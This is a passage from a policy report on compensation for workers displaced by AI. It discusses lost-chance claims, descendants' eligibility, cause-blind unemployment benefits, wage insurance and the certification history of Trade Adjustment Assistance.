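Suppose 300 people would have applied for the 15 trainee places. Each would have had a 5 per cent chance on average, so nobody can say that she would more likely than not have got one. If ten companies cancelled similar intakes and someone would have applied to them all, with the same chance at each, she would have had about a 40 per cent chance of at least one offer, which is still less than even. She also can't prove that she would have applied, because the companies never advertised.

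The losses also pass from person to person. The strongest of the 300 probably finds work elsewhere, perhaps at a hotel, and takes a job that would otherwise have gone to someone else. The person left without a job because of the cancelled intake may never have considered working in customer service.

Courts have compensated people for lost chances, but only where they could identify who had lost them. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an English case, a theatre manager had promised engagements to 12 of 50 finalists in a contest but failed to give one finalist a proper opportunity to attend the selection. Although she could not show that she would have won, the Court of Appeal upheld a jury's award of £100 for the chance she had lost. In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that people who had never applied for jobs at a discriminating company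 could still seek relief if each proved that they would have applied but for the discrimination. Where there were more such people than vacancies, some American judges have calculated the total pay lost and divided it among the group.

Dividing the loss would work badly for the trainees. If the full benefit is $10,000, the 15 lost places are worth $150,000, or $500 for each of the 300 applicants. The company broke no law by cancelling its intake, so no one would compile the 300 names for a lawsuit.

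A drafter could instead define the group by facts that officials can check, such as age and the date of leaving education. But this would pay many people who had not missed out on a job. In November 2022 about 57 per cent of the young workers in the payroll study held exposed jobs. If all of the 19 per cent shortfall were due to AI, about 12 exposed jobs would be missing for every 98 young people now at work in those firms, so paying all young workers would mean about eight payments for each missing job. The true ratio would be higher, because AI probably did not cause the whole shortfall. That makes a cash payment hard to defend. Help with training or a temporary subsidy to an employer who hires a newcomer makes more sense, because people who already have good jobs have little reason to seek either.

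### Children of displaced workers

A child whose mother loses a job hasn't lost one herself, but she can lose the income that paid for her schooling, or a home near a good school. Oreopoulos, Page and Stevens measured the long-term effect in *The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement* (2008), using Canadian administrative records on more than 39,000 fathers and their children from 1978 to 1999. They compared the sons of men who lost their jobs when firms closed in 1982 with the sons of men who had previously earned the same but kept their jobs. Using closures makes the comparison fairer because a firm that shrinks may keep its best workers, while one that closes dismisses everybody.

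Sons of displaced fathers earned about 9 per cent less a year as adults and were more likely to receive unemployment insurance and social assistance. Nearly all the effect came from families that were already poor.

Later studies in other countries generally found less harm to displaced workers' children. *Job Losses and Child Outcomes* (Bratberg, Nilsen and Vaage, 2008) found that displaced fathers in Norway lost earnings but that their children later earned about as much as others. *Consequences of Parental Job Loss on the Family Environment and on Human Capital Formation* (Mörk, Sjögren and Svaleryd, 2020) found that workplace closures in Sweden harmed parents' health and marriages but not their children's health, education or early careers. It suggested that generous unemployment insurance, free education and the second earner in most Swedish families had protected the children.

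The safety net cannot be the whole explanation, because Hilger found small effects in the United States too. *Parental Job Loss and Children's Long-Term Outcomes* (2016) used the layoffs of 7 million American fathers to compare children whose fathers were laid off before the children reached college age with those whose fathers were laid off afterwards. Family income fell sharply, but the children's college enrolment and early earnings fell only slightly. The comparison covers teenagers close to choosing a college, so it is a weaker guide to how a parent's job loss affects a six-year-old.

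Suppose the agent with 11 years at the mail-order company has a 12-year-old son who would have earned $50,000 a year as an adult if she had not been laid off. On the Canadian estimate he would lose about $4,500 a year from the late 2030s, and on the Norwegian estimate he would lose nothing. Once he starts work, officials will not be able to tell whether a modest salary is due to his mother's layoff, his choice of career or a weak year for hiring.

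A child's eligibility would be simple to prove with a birth or adoption certificate and the official record that a parent qualified. That makes a children's benefit cheap to add to an existing programme, but it would also repeat the programme's mistakes. Parents whom officials wrongly refused, or who never applied, would have no claim to pass on, and their children may be the ones who most need the benefit.

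Paying the parent promptly is therefore the better way to protect most children, particularly in poor families. A programme could add a supplement for each dependent child, or let a displaced worker pass on training money she does not want. For example, a 58-year-old agent who expects to retire soon might prefer to fund her daughter's course. The Post-9/11 GI Bill, which pays for education after US military service, already lets some service members transfer unused benefits to a spouse or child.

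### How claims pass down a family

Descent-based eligibility goes further than a child's supplement because claimants qualify through what happened to an ancestor, whatever their own circumstances. Existing programmes vary in how many generations can claim. The narrowest type is the survivor's claim, which pays someone money that a particular injured person would have received.

The compensation programme for US nuclear weapons workers has two sets of rules for paying the families of workers who have died. One part of the law pays $150,000 for radiation-related cancer. The money goes first to the worker's widow or widower, then to children of any age, then to parents, grandchildren and grandparents. A later part covers illness from toxic substances at the plants, and children qualify only if, when the worker died, they were under 18, full-time students under 23, or unable to support themselves.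 The older rule treats the payment almost as a debt to the worker that the family inherits, while the newer one compensates people who depended on the worker's wages. Both rely on evidence that the worker was harmed.

Congress drew the line differently for Japanese Americans interned during the Second World War. The Civil Liberties Act of 1988 paid $20,000 to each former internee who was alive on the day the President signed it. If an internee died after that day but before payment, the money went to the surviving spouse, or else to the children, or else to the parents. The children of internees who had died before then received nothing on their parents' behalf. The cut-off was harsh on those families, but it limited the number of claims and the family relationships officials had to check.

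Reparations for American slavery cannot work that way, because everyone enslaved under it has died. In *From Here to Equality* (2020), the economist William Darity and the writer Kirsten Mullen propose two conditions for claimants. They must show that at least one of their ancestors was enslaved in the United States after the country's foundation, and they must have identified themselves as Black, African American or a similar term at least 12 years before the programme, or a commission to study it, began. The second condition deters people from adopting an identity to claim reparations.

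In March 2022, California's reparations task force voted five to four to base eligibility on lineage rather than race, limiting it to African Americans descended from an enslaved person or from a free Black person living in the United States before the end of the 19th century. The second route helps families whose ancestors were free but suffered under the same laws, and spares them from having to prove enslavement. The task force's 2023 final report used ancestry to decide who qualified and years of residence in California to estimate each person's losses. For worse health, for example, its economists estimated a loss of $13,619 per year of residence.

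Evanston, a city near Chicago, tied its reparations programme to one local harm, discrimination in housing. It offered $25,000 to Black people who had lived there as adults between 1919 and 1969 and to their direct descendants. People who could show that the city's housing policies had discriminated against them after 1969 could also apply. At first, recipients could use the money only to buy, repair or pay off a home. The city gave priority to the 1919–1969 residents and drew 16 of them by lot in January 2022. A descendant has to prove only an ancestor's address in those years and her own relationship to that ancestor.

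| Rule | Ancestor's loss | Who may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons workers, cancer | Illness, proved for the individual | Spouse, then children of any age, then other relatives |
| Weapons workers, toxic substances | The same | Spouse, then children who were dependent at the death |
| Civil Liberties Act | Internment | Spouse, children or parents, if the internee died after the Act |
| Evanston | Residence during years of discrimination | Any direct descendant, after former residents |
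| California task force | Enslavement, or being Black and free before 1900 | Any African American descendant |
| Darity and Mullen | Enslavement | Any descendant who also meets the identity test |

Descent becomes harder to prove the further back it goes. The US census first recorded most formerly enslaved people by name in 1870. The slave schedules of 1850 and 1860 named the owner but listed only the age, sex and colour of each enslaved person, so families often cannot trace their ancestors before 1870. In October 2025, three years after the task force's vote, California passed a law to pay for university research into how to verify descent.

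### Whether descent suits losses to AI

The argument for including descendants is that a worker's losses can still harm her family after she dies. A displaced worker may sell her house, spend her pension savings and have nothing to leave, so her children and grandchildren start with less. If governments refuse or delay payment until she has died, they still owe the debt, and limiting payment to living workers would reward the delay. Darity and Mullen make a similar point about slavery, whose victims' families went unpaid while the losses accumulated as missing wealth. Trade Adjustment Assistance certified nobody for its first seven years, so workers displaced by AI could realistically face a long wait too.

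The strength of this argument depends on how much of a loss each generation passes on. Economists' estimates for earnings in the United States are often around 40 per cent. At that rate, if AI permanently cuts a worker's earnings by 25 per cent, her child would on average earn about 10 per cent less, her grandchild 4 per cent less and her great-grandchild 1.6 per cent less. This arithmetic leaves out wealth, which may persist for longer, and the further legal discrimination that descendants of enslaved people faced for a century after emancipation. An agent's grandchildren would not face comparable discrimination because of her old job.

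The number of people with a claim grows with each generation. If AI displaced one worker in ten and families mixed at random, 34 per cent of people would have at least one displaced grandparent, and 57 per cent at least one displaced great-grandparent. The real shares would be lower, because displaced workers tend to live near and marry each other. But by the third generation the programme would still be paying a large part of the population for a loss of one or two per cent.

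Dividing each original claim among the heirs keeps the total down, but the shares soon become absurdly small. In the late 19th century the US government divided much tribal land into individual plots and held them in trust, and ownership split further each time an owner died. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987) the Supreme Court described one 40-acre tract with 439 owners, where the heir with the smallest share was due one cent every 177 years. The tract earned $1,080 a year and cost an estimated $17,560 a year to administer.

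Descendants of workers displaced by AI could prove their ancestry more easily than descendants of enslaved people can, because modern birth records are good. Proving the ancestor's loss would be harder. The agents at the mail-order company can hardly prove today that AI took their jobs, and a grandchild in 2080 would have to prove it without the budgets or any testimony from the managers or agents.

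Basing eligibility on descent also treats equally poor people differently. Two 20-year-olds with the same income and schooling would receive different help because one had a grandmother in customer service. Defenders of reparations answer that need is irrelevant because the payment settles a debt and isn't meant to relieve poverty. That answer is stronger when a government enforced the original wrong. A company that lawfully replaces its customer service workers with software has wronged them less clearly, if at all, and most people who favour compensating them do so because the loss is hard to bear.

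The legal risks differ as well. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that ancestry can stand in for race and struck down a rule that let only descendants of Hawaii's early inhabitants vote for certain state officials. Since 2024, Evanston has faced a federal lawsuit alleging that its programme discriminates by race. Descent from a laid-off customer-service agent is not defined by race, so courts would probably judge it much more leniently.

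The strongest objection to including descendants is that the first workers displaced by AI are still alive. The agents lost their jobs in 2026, and a baby born to one of them that year will probably not look for work until the 2040s. Descent tests exist mainly because governments failed to pay the people they should have paid, and a new programme can still pay the displaced workers themselves. Borrowing the survivor's clause makes sense, so that if an agent dies while officials are deciding her claim, her spouse or children receive what she was due. Keeping permanent records of who applied and why officials refused claims also costs little, and a later legislature could use them if it decides that the refusals were wrong.

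No known AI proposal gives anyone a claim through a parent or earlier ancestor. AI Dividend, the small private scheme that also counts lost "opportunities", comes closest to covering people whom employers never hired, but the loss must be the applicant's own. Other ideas would cover children regardless of what happened to their parents. In May 2026 Newsom raised the possibility of universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in the economy's assets. A laid-off agent's son and a warehouse worker's son would then each have the same claim in his own name.

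## Helping every displaced worker, whatever the cause

A legislature can help all displaced workers instead of trying to identify those displaced by AI. At the mail-order company, a cause-blind benefit would reach all 60 agents, plus any warehouse staff who lost their jobs when the retail client left, and nobody would have to decide whether AI explains 12 of the layoffs or 15. Officials would still check each worker's past earnings and whether she had resigned or committed misconduct. State unemployment insurance offices already make these checks without asking whether a machine or a lost client caused the layoff, so the legislature would mostly be improving an existing programme.

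### The argument for dropping the cause test

Leibenluft bases the argument on the record of Trade Adjustment Assistance, whose officials, in his account, put more effort into excluding ineligible workers than into enrolling eligible ones. He cites an estimate by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that Chinese imports cost the United States as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year. The cause test can't explain that whole gap, since many workers never applied, but it gave officials a reason to refuse people and applicants a reason to expect refusal.

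He also thinks a cause test is unfair to low earners. Suppose an AI programme replaces 75 per cent of pay for 18 months, while ordinary unemployment insurance replaces half for 26 weeks. A marketing analyst on $90,000 whom AI displaces from the mail-order company would receive $101,250. A warehouse packer on $32,000, laid off because the client left, would receive $8,000. A legislature could narrow that gap and keep the cause test by capping weekly payments. But the packer would have received $36,000 if AI had taken her job, and a cap low enough to remove that $28,000 difference would leave the AI programme paying no more than ordinary unemployment insurance.

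Helping every displaced worker also makes practical sense. If AI changes jobs in most industries, as Leibenluft expects, a programme only for workers displaced by AI would end up covering a large share of all displaced workers anyway, while still paying investigators to exclude the rest. He advises legislators to risk including too many people rather than too few, because helping other displaced workers does good too. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, takes a similar position in *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*. It would raise and lengthen unemployment benefits for everyone, and warns that a separate AI programme would have trouble with eligibility criteria and would depend on Congress to keep renewing it.

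### Cost, deeper losses and special remedies

The most obvious objection to compensating every displaced worker is the cost. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures imply about 2.5 million displaced workers a year, while Challenger counted 142,393 AI cuts between January and November 2026. A $10,000 payment would cost about $1.4 billion for the AI group and $25 billion for everyone. Splitting the $1.4 billion among all displaced workers would give each about $580. Challenger may be missing most AI layoffs, but even if the true number were ten times higher, paying everyone would cost about 1.7 times as much as paying only the AI group. The savings on investigations and appeals would be far smaller than the difference.

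Some shocks also do more damage than others. Leibenluft accepts that job losses from trade seem to have hurt people and places more than other job losses, because they hit the same towns at once. Kaymak's finding that workers in AI-exposed occupations now take longer to find new jobs suggests that AI could do something similar. A benefit can allow for this without a cause test if it rises with the size of the loss. An agent who searches for five months draws more unemployment insurance than one who searches for two, whatever the reason for her longer search. This works less well when a town loses its main employer, because shops and house prices suffer along with the laid-off workers.

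A third objection is that a special harm may deserve a special remedy. The Redwood law is a strong example, since Congress itself ended the logging and owed the loggers something it did not owe other unemployed people. The claim is weaker when a private company buys software. AI may still call for a different kind of help, because a worker whose whole occupation is shrinking needs retraining more than one whose employer lost a client. But a caseworker can judge that from the local job market, and a worker placed in the wrong course by mistake would still receive the basic benefit.

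Leibenluft proposes raising the minimum support for all displaced workers and adding targeted help for people whom a new kind of shock has hurt in a distinctive way. Only the targeted help would then depend on a cause test.

### From Nixon's proposal to the Wyden bill

President Richard Nixon proposed in 1973 to shrink Trade Adjustment Assistance and eventually replace it with better unemployment benefits for all. He wanted national minimum standards for state-run unemployment insurance, which varied widely in generosity. Workers would have received at least half their usual pay, up to a state maximum of no less than two-thirds of the state's average wage. In 1974 Congress instead kept the separate trade programme and made it more generous, and it never passed the national standards.

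Since 1982, successive federal laws have offered retraining, but little income support, to workers displaced for any reason. In 1994 President Clinton proposed merging the programme for workers displaced by trade into a single scheme for all displaced workers. President Obama proposed much the same in 2012, for up to a million workers a year, but Congress passed neither proposal.

Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, of October 2026, is the latest attempt. It would leave unemployment insurance with the states but require them to meet several standards by January 2028, which the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) sets out:

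- at least 26 weeks of benefits
- a weekly benefit equal to 75 per cent of average weekly pay in the worker's best recent quarter, unless the state maximum is lower
- a state maximum of at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage, the same fraction that Nixon wanted
- benefits for people seeking part-time work, if they want at least 20 hours a week or half their usual hours.

An agent who earned $46,000 a year, or $11,500 a quarter, would receive 0.75 × $11,500 ÷ 13, or about $663 a week, for a total of $17,250 over 26 weeks. The same formula would give the marketing analyst on $90,000 a year $1,298 a week. But if the state's average weekly wage were $1,350 and the state set its maximum benefit at the lowest level allowed, $900, she would receive $900, about half her old pay. The agent would still receive 75% of old pay, so the maximum achieves much of what Leibenluft wants for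 low earners.

The bill would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people whom ordinary unemployment insurance leaves out, including gig workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). An earlier version of the legislation, which gives an idea of the allowance's likely size, offered $250 a week for 26 weeks, less any unemployment benefit, and covered new entrants and the self-employed, according to the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* from Senator Bennet's office (2025). On those terms, a trainee whom the mail-order company never hired could receive up to $6,500 while she looked for work, and a freelancer who had lost two-thirds of her hours could claim as partially unemployed, without either having to show that AI was involved.

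How long benefits would last depends on the unemployment rate. The 2025 version added weeks in steps:

| Average unemployment rate over three months | Extra weeks | Total with the regular 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 | 39 |
| 6.5% | 26 | 52 |
| 7.5% | 39 | 65 |
| 8.5% | 52 | 78 |

Like Blake, CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* gives 52 weeks as the maximum under the 2026 bill. If the new bill adds weeks the same way as the old one, the maximum is actually 78 weeks.

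These steps suit a recession better than a shock to particular occupations. In the 2025 version, 13 extra weeks also became available when the national unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous year, which would take roughly 850,000 more unemployed people. If half of the country's 1.7 million general secretaries lost their jobs in a year and found no others, the rate would only just reach that trigger. With unemployment at 4.0 per cent in November 2026, a laid-off call-centre agent would get 26 weeks, even if every call centre in the country had stopped hiring.

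The bill deals with this through Transition Wages, a separate programme that its sponsors reserve for workers displaced by AI. It would pay them for up to 26 additional weeks while they retrain, according to Blake, who also cites a Roll Call report of income support lasting up to two years. A worker would have to enrol in training to qualify, but somebody would still have to decide whether AI had displaced her. If Transition Wages paid the same weekly amount as unemployment insurance, being classed as displaced by AI would be worth another $17,250 to the agent earning $46,000, as much as her whole regular benefit.

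*Resilient by Design* proposes a similar division. Workers displaced by AI would get extended benefits, retraining and wage insurance, and an income guarantee would follow only if joblessness became widespread and lasting.

### The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund

The European Union at first limited aid to workers displaced by a particular cause, but later dropped that test. The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund opened in 2007 to help workers who lost their jobs because of major changes in world trade. After a mass layoff, a national government can apply to the fund, which pays part of the cost of job-search help, retraining and support for starting a business. Unemployment benefits remain a national responsibility.

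| From | Qualifying causes | Job losses normally required within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Changes in world trade | 1,000 |
| 2009 | World trade and, until the end of 2011, the financial crisis | 500 |
| 2014 | World trade or a global economic crisis | 500 |
| 2021 | Any major restructuring, including automation | 200 |

The European Commission proposed the last change partly because governments found it hard to prove that trade or a crisis had caused a particular layoff. Since 2021 a government has only had to show that a large enough restructuring took place. The lost jobs can be at one company and its suppliers, or spread over six months among small firms in the same industry and region. The mail-order company's 60 agents would still normally get nothing, because 60 is well short of the 200 required. A size threshold is far easier to check than a cause, but it excludes workers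 for a reason unrelated to their loss.

Widening the test did not bring many claims. By 2024 the fund had committed roughly €700 million to about 180 layoffs affecting some 170,000 workers, or around €4,100 per worker. The American trade programme certified more workers than that, about 280,000, in the 2010 fiscal year alone. In 2024 EU governments cut the fund's annual ceiling from €186 million to €30 million, in 2018 prices, because so much of it went unspent. The low use is weak evidence of how many people would qualify elsewhere under a rule that ignores the cause of job loss. Governments applying to the fund must share the cost and prepare a detailed application, and they can often get money for similar training from the much larger European Social Fund.

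Evaluations of the fund have been mixed. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, found in 2013 that nearly all eligible workers had received well-coordinated, personal help. But it found that a third of the money had been spent on income support that national governments would have paid anyway, and that approval took 41 weeks on average. In 2018 the economists Grégory Claeys and André Sapir of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, concluded that the fund had reached only a small share of the Europeans who lost jobs to globalisation, and recommended a lower threshold and a wider range of causes. According to the Commission's own reviews, between 50 and 60 per cent of participants found work. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because many participants would have found jobs anyway.

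### Wage insurance

Wage insurance bases payments on the gap between a worker's old and new pay, which officials can calculate from payroll records. Under the version that Trade Adjustment Assistance used from 2011, a worker had to be at least 50 and earn no more than $50,000 in the new job. That job had to be full-time, or at least 20 hours a week combined with approved training. The programme paid half the gap for up to two years, for a total of up to $10,000.

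Suppose six people leave the mail-order company, five of them agents on $46,000 and one a supervisor on $70,000:

| Person | New pay | Payment per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, 54 | $34,000 | $6,000 | $10,000, reached after 20 months |
| Agent, 61 | $42,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Agent, 52 | $46,000 | Nothing, because she lost no pay | $0 |
| Agent, 49 | $34,000 | Nothing, because she is too young | $0 |
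| Agent, 57 | No job yet | Nothing until she finds one | $0 |
| Supervisor, 55 | $52,000 | Nothing, because the new job pays too much | $0 |

The 54-year-old's income is $40,000 until her payments run out and $34,000 after that. She also has a reason to accept the job sooner, because wage insurance begins when she starts work, whereas unemployment insurance stops.

Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive measured the programme's effect by comparing trade-displaced workers just under its minimum age of 50 with those just over it. The two groups should be alike in almost every way except that only the older one could claim wage insurance. According to Leibenluft's summary, eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 per cent during the two years after displacement, before the effect faded to zero. Over four years the older group earned about $18,000 more, well above the programme's $10,000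 maximum payment. Since the employment effect faded, much of the gain probably came from getting back to work sooner. The economists also found that wage insurance returned more to the government than it cost, even before counting any savings on disability benefits.

This is good evidence for workers aged about 50 in a programme with unusually long benefits, but a weaker forecast for everyone else. Workers just under 50 could draw trade allowances for many months while they trained, so part of the public saving probably came from older workers who skipped those allowances. A national scheme would save less where workers would otherwise receive 26 weeks of ordinary unemployment insurance.

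A Canadian experiment in the 1990s was less encouraging. The government offered randomly chosen displaced workers, of any age, three-quarters of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. About a fifth collected the supplement. The offer raised the share in full-time work by around four percentage points, but workers who were offered it drew about as much unemployment insurance as the control group. Wage insurance probably helps most people who take it up, but it may not pay for itself.

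The trade programme's version still had a cause test, because officials had to certify the layoff before anybody could claim, but the payment can be calculated without one. In January 2016 Obama proposed the same payment, half the gap between old and new wages up to $10,000 over two years, for workers of any age who had spent at least three years with their old employer and earned less than $50,000 in the new job. In *Wage insurance*, Litan (2016) had presented the policy as one that both parties might accept, but Congress did not take it up.

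About 1.1 million people a year lose a job they have held for at least three years, and about two-thirds of them find work. If half of those earn less than before, as in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey, some 370,000 people a year would have a claim. Paying each of them the full $10,000 would cost $3.7 billion. This is a rough ceiling, since many would have lost only a little pay and an income limit would exclude some claimants. Even the ceiling is much less than the $25 billion cost of a flat payment to everyone displaced, because the money goes only to people who have found work and earn less than before.

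Some wage insurance money would go to people who would have taken the same lower-paid job without it. Employers might offer less to applicants they know have wage insurance, though employers would gain little from this with payments limited to $10,000 over two years.

### Workers whom cause-blind benefits still miss

Unemployment insurance and wage insurance both cover only people whose jobs ended, so the freelancers who lost two-thirds of their work and the trainees whom the company never hired would get nothing unless a legislature added a benefit like Wyden's jobseeker's allowance. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth warns policymakers to plan for these limits before large numbers of workers need help.

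Someone who keeps her job at lower pay is harder to help. If the company moves one of the remaining 140 agents to a junior role at $38,000, she loses $8,000 a year but has no claim, because she hasn't lost her job. This group could be large if Edlich and Slok are right that AI has mainly slowed pay growth in exposed occupations. Even wage insurance would miss a worker whose pay rose more slowly than it would have without AI, since nobody records the raises she did not get.

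Wyden's bill would let more people claim benefits after leaving a job for good cause, but that might not help the agent who resigned in February when she heard the AI system was coming. The reasons in the 2025 version included harassment, a sick relative and the loss of child care, but not expecting a layoff. She might still have qualified for that version's allowance, which did not depend on why a person's last job ended.

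Unemployment benefits and the proposed allowance also require people to look for work. A 60-year-old agent who gives up after applying for jobs for five months loses her benefit. She doesn't get wage insurance either, because she has no new wage, but she would get a universal payment.

Workers who do qualify usually keep losing pay long after the help ends. If the 54-year-old agent earns $34,000 a year until she retires at 65, she will lose $132,000 in pay over those 11 years, and wage insurance will replace $10,000 of it.

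## Certifying claims: the record of Trade Adjustment Assistance

Even with a benefit that ignores the cause of job loss, extra help reserved for workers displaced by AI, such as the Transition Wages in Senator Wyden's bill, would depend on certification. This is the official decision that a group of workers meets the eligibility rule. The US Labor Department made tens of thousands of these decisions under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Auditors, judges and economists have reviewed many of them, and their findings are the best guide to how officials would handle claims about AI.

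### How a petition worked

Workers applied as a group, through a petition filed by three or more people from the same employer, their union, the employer, or a state or local employment office. Petitioners had to describe what the workers made and explain why they thought imports had caused the job losses. The regulations also invited details such as the tariff heading of the competing imports, which few laid-off workers would know. The trade lawyer Brooks-Rubin (2005), in *The Certification Process for Trade Adjustment Assistance*, complained that petitioners had little guidance on presenting a claim, although the legal standard required detailed facts about a plant and its industry.

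By the mid-2000s the main route to certification had four parts. A drafter might be tempted to copy it for AI:

| What officials had to establish | In a trade case | For the mail-order agents |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | A significant share of the workforce had lost their jobs or was about to | 60 of 200 agents |
| Falling business | The firm's sales or production had dropped | True only because the retail client left |
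| An outside change | Imports of competing products had risen | AI now does more of the work |
| Cause | Imports "contributed importantly" to the job losses and to the drop in business | AI contributed importantly to the job losses |

In an AI programme, the requirement of falling business would exclude the clearest cases of displacement, because a company that replaces its agents with software can keep its sales steady or increase them. A better model is another route into TAA, which allowed workers to qualify if their firm had moved production to certain foreign countries, whether or not its sales had fallen. For AI, officials would ask whether software now does the work.

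From 2002 the law also covered workers at a firm's suppliers. Those who made parts for a company with a certified layoff could qualify if that company bought at least 20 per cent of their employer's output, or if losing its business contributed importantly to their own layoffs. A similar clause would help workers at the call centre that used to take the mail-order company's overflow calls.

The investigation usually began with a questionnaire to the employer, often to someone in human resources. Officials asked whether the firm now imported things it used to make and whether it had moved work abroad or planned to. They also checked national import statistics. If imports had risen, they might survey up to six of the firm's customers to find out whether those customers had switched to foreign suppliers. An AI programme would need a similar survey whenever a company lost business to an automated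 rival.

From 2002, officials had 40 days to decide. If they approved, the state employment agency contacted the workers, who then had to apply individually for benefits. Many never did. If officials refused, the workers had 30 days to ask the department to reconsider. They could also appeal within 60 days to the Court of International Trade, a federal court that mostly hears customs and import disputes.

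### What the wording of the test did

The 1962 law had required workers to prove both that imports were the major factor in their job loss and that tariff cuts under a trade agreement were the major cause of the rise in imports. Shoe workers could show that cheap foreign shoes had closed their factory and still be denied benefits if the shoes were cheap because foreign wages were low. Only about 40,000 workers received benefits under that law, none of them in its first seven years, according to GAO's *Information on the 1974 Trade Act Worker Adjustment Assistance Program Certification Process* (1982).

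In 1974 Congress dropped the link to tariff cuts, changed the causal test for imports from "major" to "contributed importantly", and moved certification decisions from a trade commission to the Labor Department. The Senate Finance Committee's *Trade Act Amendments of 1981* (1981) called this a significant relaxation. By September 1981 about 1.3 million workers had received a total of $3.9 billion. That was roughly 200,000 workers a year, compared with about 3,200 a year under the old law.

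The new wording does not explain all of that increase, because a slump in the car industry raised the numbers in fiscal 1980 and 1981. Without those two years, the average is still about 113,000 a year, about 35 times the old figure. Imports were also growing, and the change of agency may have contributed, but such a large gap is strong evidence that the old test was close to impossible to pass.

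A legislator could easily recreate the 1962 test for AI without noticing. Suppose a bill compensated only workers who lost their jobs to AI systems that a federal tax break had encouraged companies to buy. Workers would have to prove both that AI took their jobs and that the tax break led to the purchase. If half of all groups of workers could prove each link, and success on one did not affect the other, only a quarter could prove both.

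The looser test was hard to apply consistently. GAO's *Certifying Workers for Adjustment Assistance* (1977) found that in the test's first year, officials had no specific criteria for judging petitions and made inconsistent decisions because they interpreted the law differently. The department's manual for investigators described "contributed importantly" as the hardest part of the law to apply, and called it impractical to set out specific procedures for it. Officials could therefore apply the phrase more strictly without anyone changing its wording.

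### How approvals collapsed in 1981

GAO's 1982 figures allow a comparison by petitions and by the workers they covered:

| Year | Petitions decided | Petitions approved | Workers covered | Workers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 2,008 | 50% | 246,656 | 68% |
| 1979 | 2,073 | 48% | 292,979 | 75% |
| 1980 | 3,213 | 38% | 770,020 | 76% |
| 1981 | 2,626 | 16% | 316,549 | 13% |
| 1982, January to June | 726 | 19% | 81,870 | 16% |

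The two measures differ in 1980 because of April and May, when officials decided cases covering 456,539 workers, probably mostly carmakers' employees, and approved 92 per cent of them. In the other ten months they approved about half of the workers. The Labor Department's table, *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA)*, which uses fiscal years, shows certifications covering 688,923 workers in 1980 and 17,503 in 1982.

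In 1981 Congress tightened the wording from "contributed importantly" to "substantial cause", which meant that imports had to be at least as important as any other cause. (It later restored the old wording.) But the change applied only to petitions filed after 8 February 1982, and officials had not started on those when GAO finished its fieldwork in mid-July. Officials had therefore refused five in six petitions during 1981 under the same wording that had let in three-quarters of the workers a year earlier.

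Officials approved 47 per cent of car-related petitions in 1980 and 9 per cent in 1981, partly because different people were applying. News of the carmakers' success brought in petitions from car dealerships and parts factories. The law did not allow officials to certify a parts maker because of imports of finished cars, since a bumper does not compete with a car. Dealership staff qualified only if a carmaker owned the dealership.

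The approval rate for all other petitions also fell, though, from 34 per cent to 18. Some of these petitions came from steel and rubber firms that likewise blamed imported cars, but officials had also become stricter. Eight of the 12 investigators GAO interviewed said the department was refusing borderline cases it would have approved before 1981. Spending in fiscal 1980 had exceeded the estimate by about $1.2 billion, and the new Reagan administration was cutting budgets.

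In June 1981 the department also moved the certification office to a different branch, where an assistant secretary asked to see the paperwork whenever staff recommended approving a petition that covered 50 or more workers. He raised the threshold to more than 500 workers within about a month, but by then the practice was known as the "Fifty Worker Rule", and many investigators took it to mean that the department wanted to refuse large groups. GAO found no evidence of direct pressure to refuse petitions, but the review itself gave investigators a reason to do so, because only approvals were reviewed and a refusal avoided the scrutiny.

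GAO could not measure how much each factor mattered, but its sample allows a rough guess. Investigators and their team leaders considered four of 30 refused petitions borderline. If the same share of all 2,215 refusals in 1981 was borderline, approving all the borderline petitions would have raised the approval rate from 16 to about 27 per cent, well below the 38 per cent of 1980. Thirty cases from two months are too few to rely on, but the calculation suggests that the change of mood and the change in applicants both mattered a good deal.

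Spending on an AI programme would also jump in the same year as layoffs, and its administrators would come under the same pressure. Two precautions would be inexpensive. Senior officials could review a random sample of both approvals and refusals. The regulations could also set a numerical causal standard, for example by presuming that AI "contributed importantly" if it explains at least 15 per cent of the job losses. The mail-order agents would qualify under either way of counting, since AI explains 12 or 15 of the 60 layoffs, or 20 or 25 per cent. A numerical threshold would shut out groups that fall just below it, but any change to it would be visible to everyone.

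### Flaws in the investigations

In 1992 GAO checked whether investigators had followed the department's own procedures. From a random sample of 150 petitions, it estimated that 63 per cent of the investigations in 1990 and 1991 had flaws, give or take eight points. The flaws were about as common in approvals (60 per cent) as in refusals (65 per cent). GAO did not try to judge which decisions were wrong, so the estimate does not show how many were. Some errors probably led the department to certify workers whom trade had not harmed.

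The problems affected every stage:

- **Company information.** In 41 per cent of all cases it was incomplete, inaccurate or unsupported.
- **Import statistics.** In 26 per cent, officials skipped the analysis or got it wrong, for instance by looking at nine months when their own policy required at least two years.
- **Customer surveys.** About 55 per cent of investigations used one, and 82 per cent of those had problems.

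Officials denied one petition after surveying two of the firm's four customers, which together accounted for about 30 per cent of its business. One was buying imports. At the other, they reached only an employee who said she was not qualified to answer but didn't think the company imported.

An official told GAO that investigators "take whatever they can get to finish in 60 days", the deadline at the time. Investigations had been much slower in the early 1980s. In GAO's sample of 30 refusals from 1981, the average petition had taken 327 days, and the customer surveys alone took five months on average. Six of the 18 surveys still covered less than 30 per cent of the firm's sales, and one covered 2.8 per cent. The extra time had not produced better evidence, because employers were reluctant to hand over customer lists and officials rarely checked the replies.

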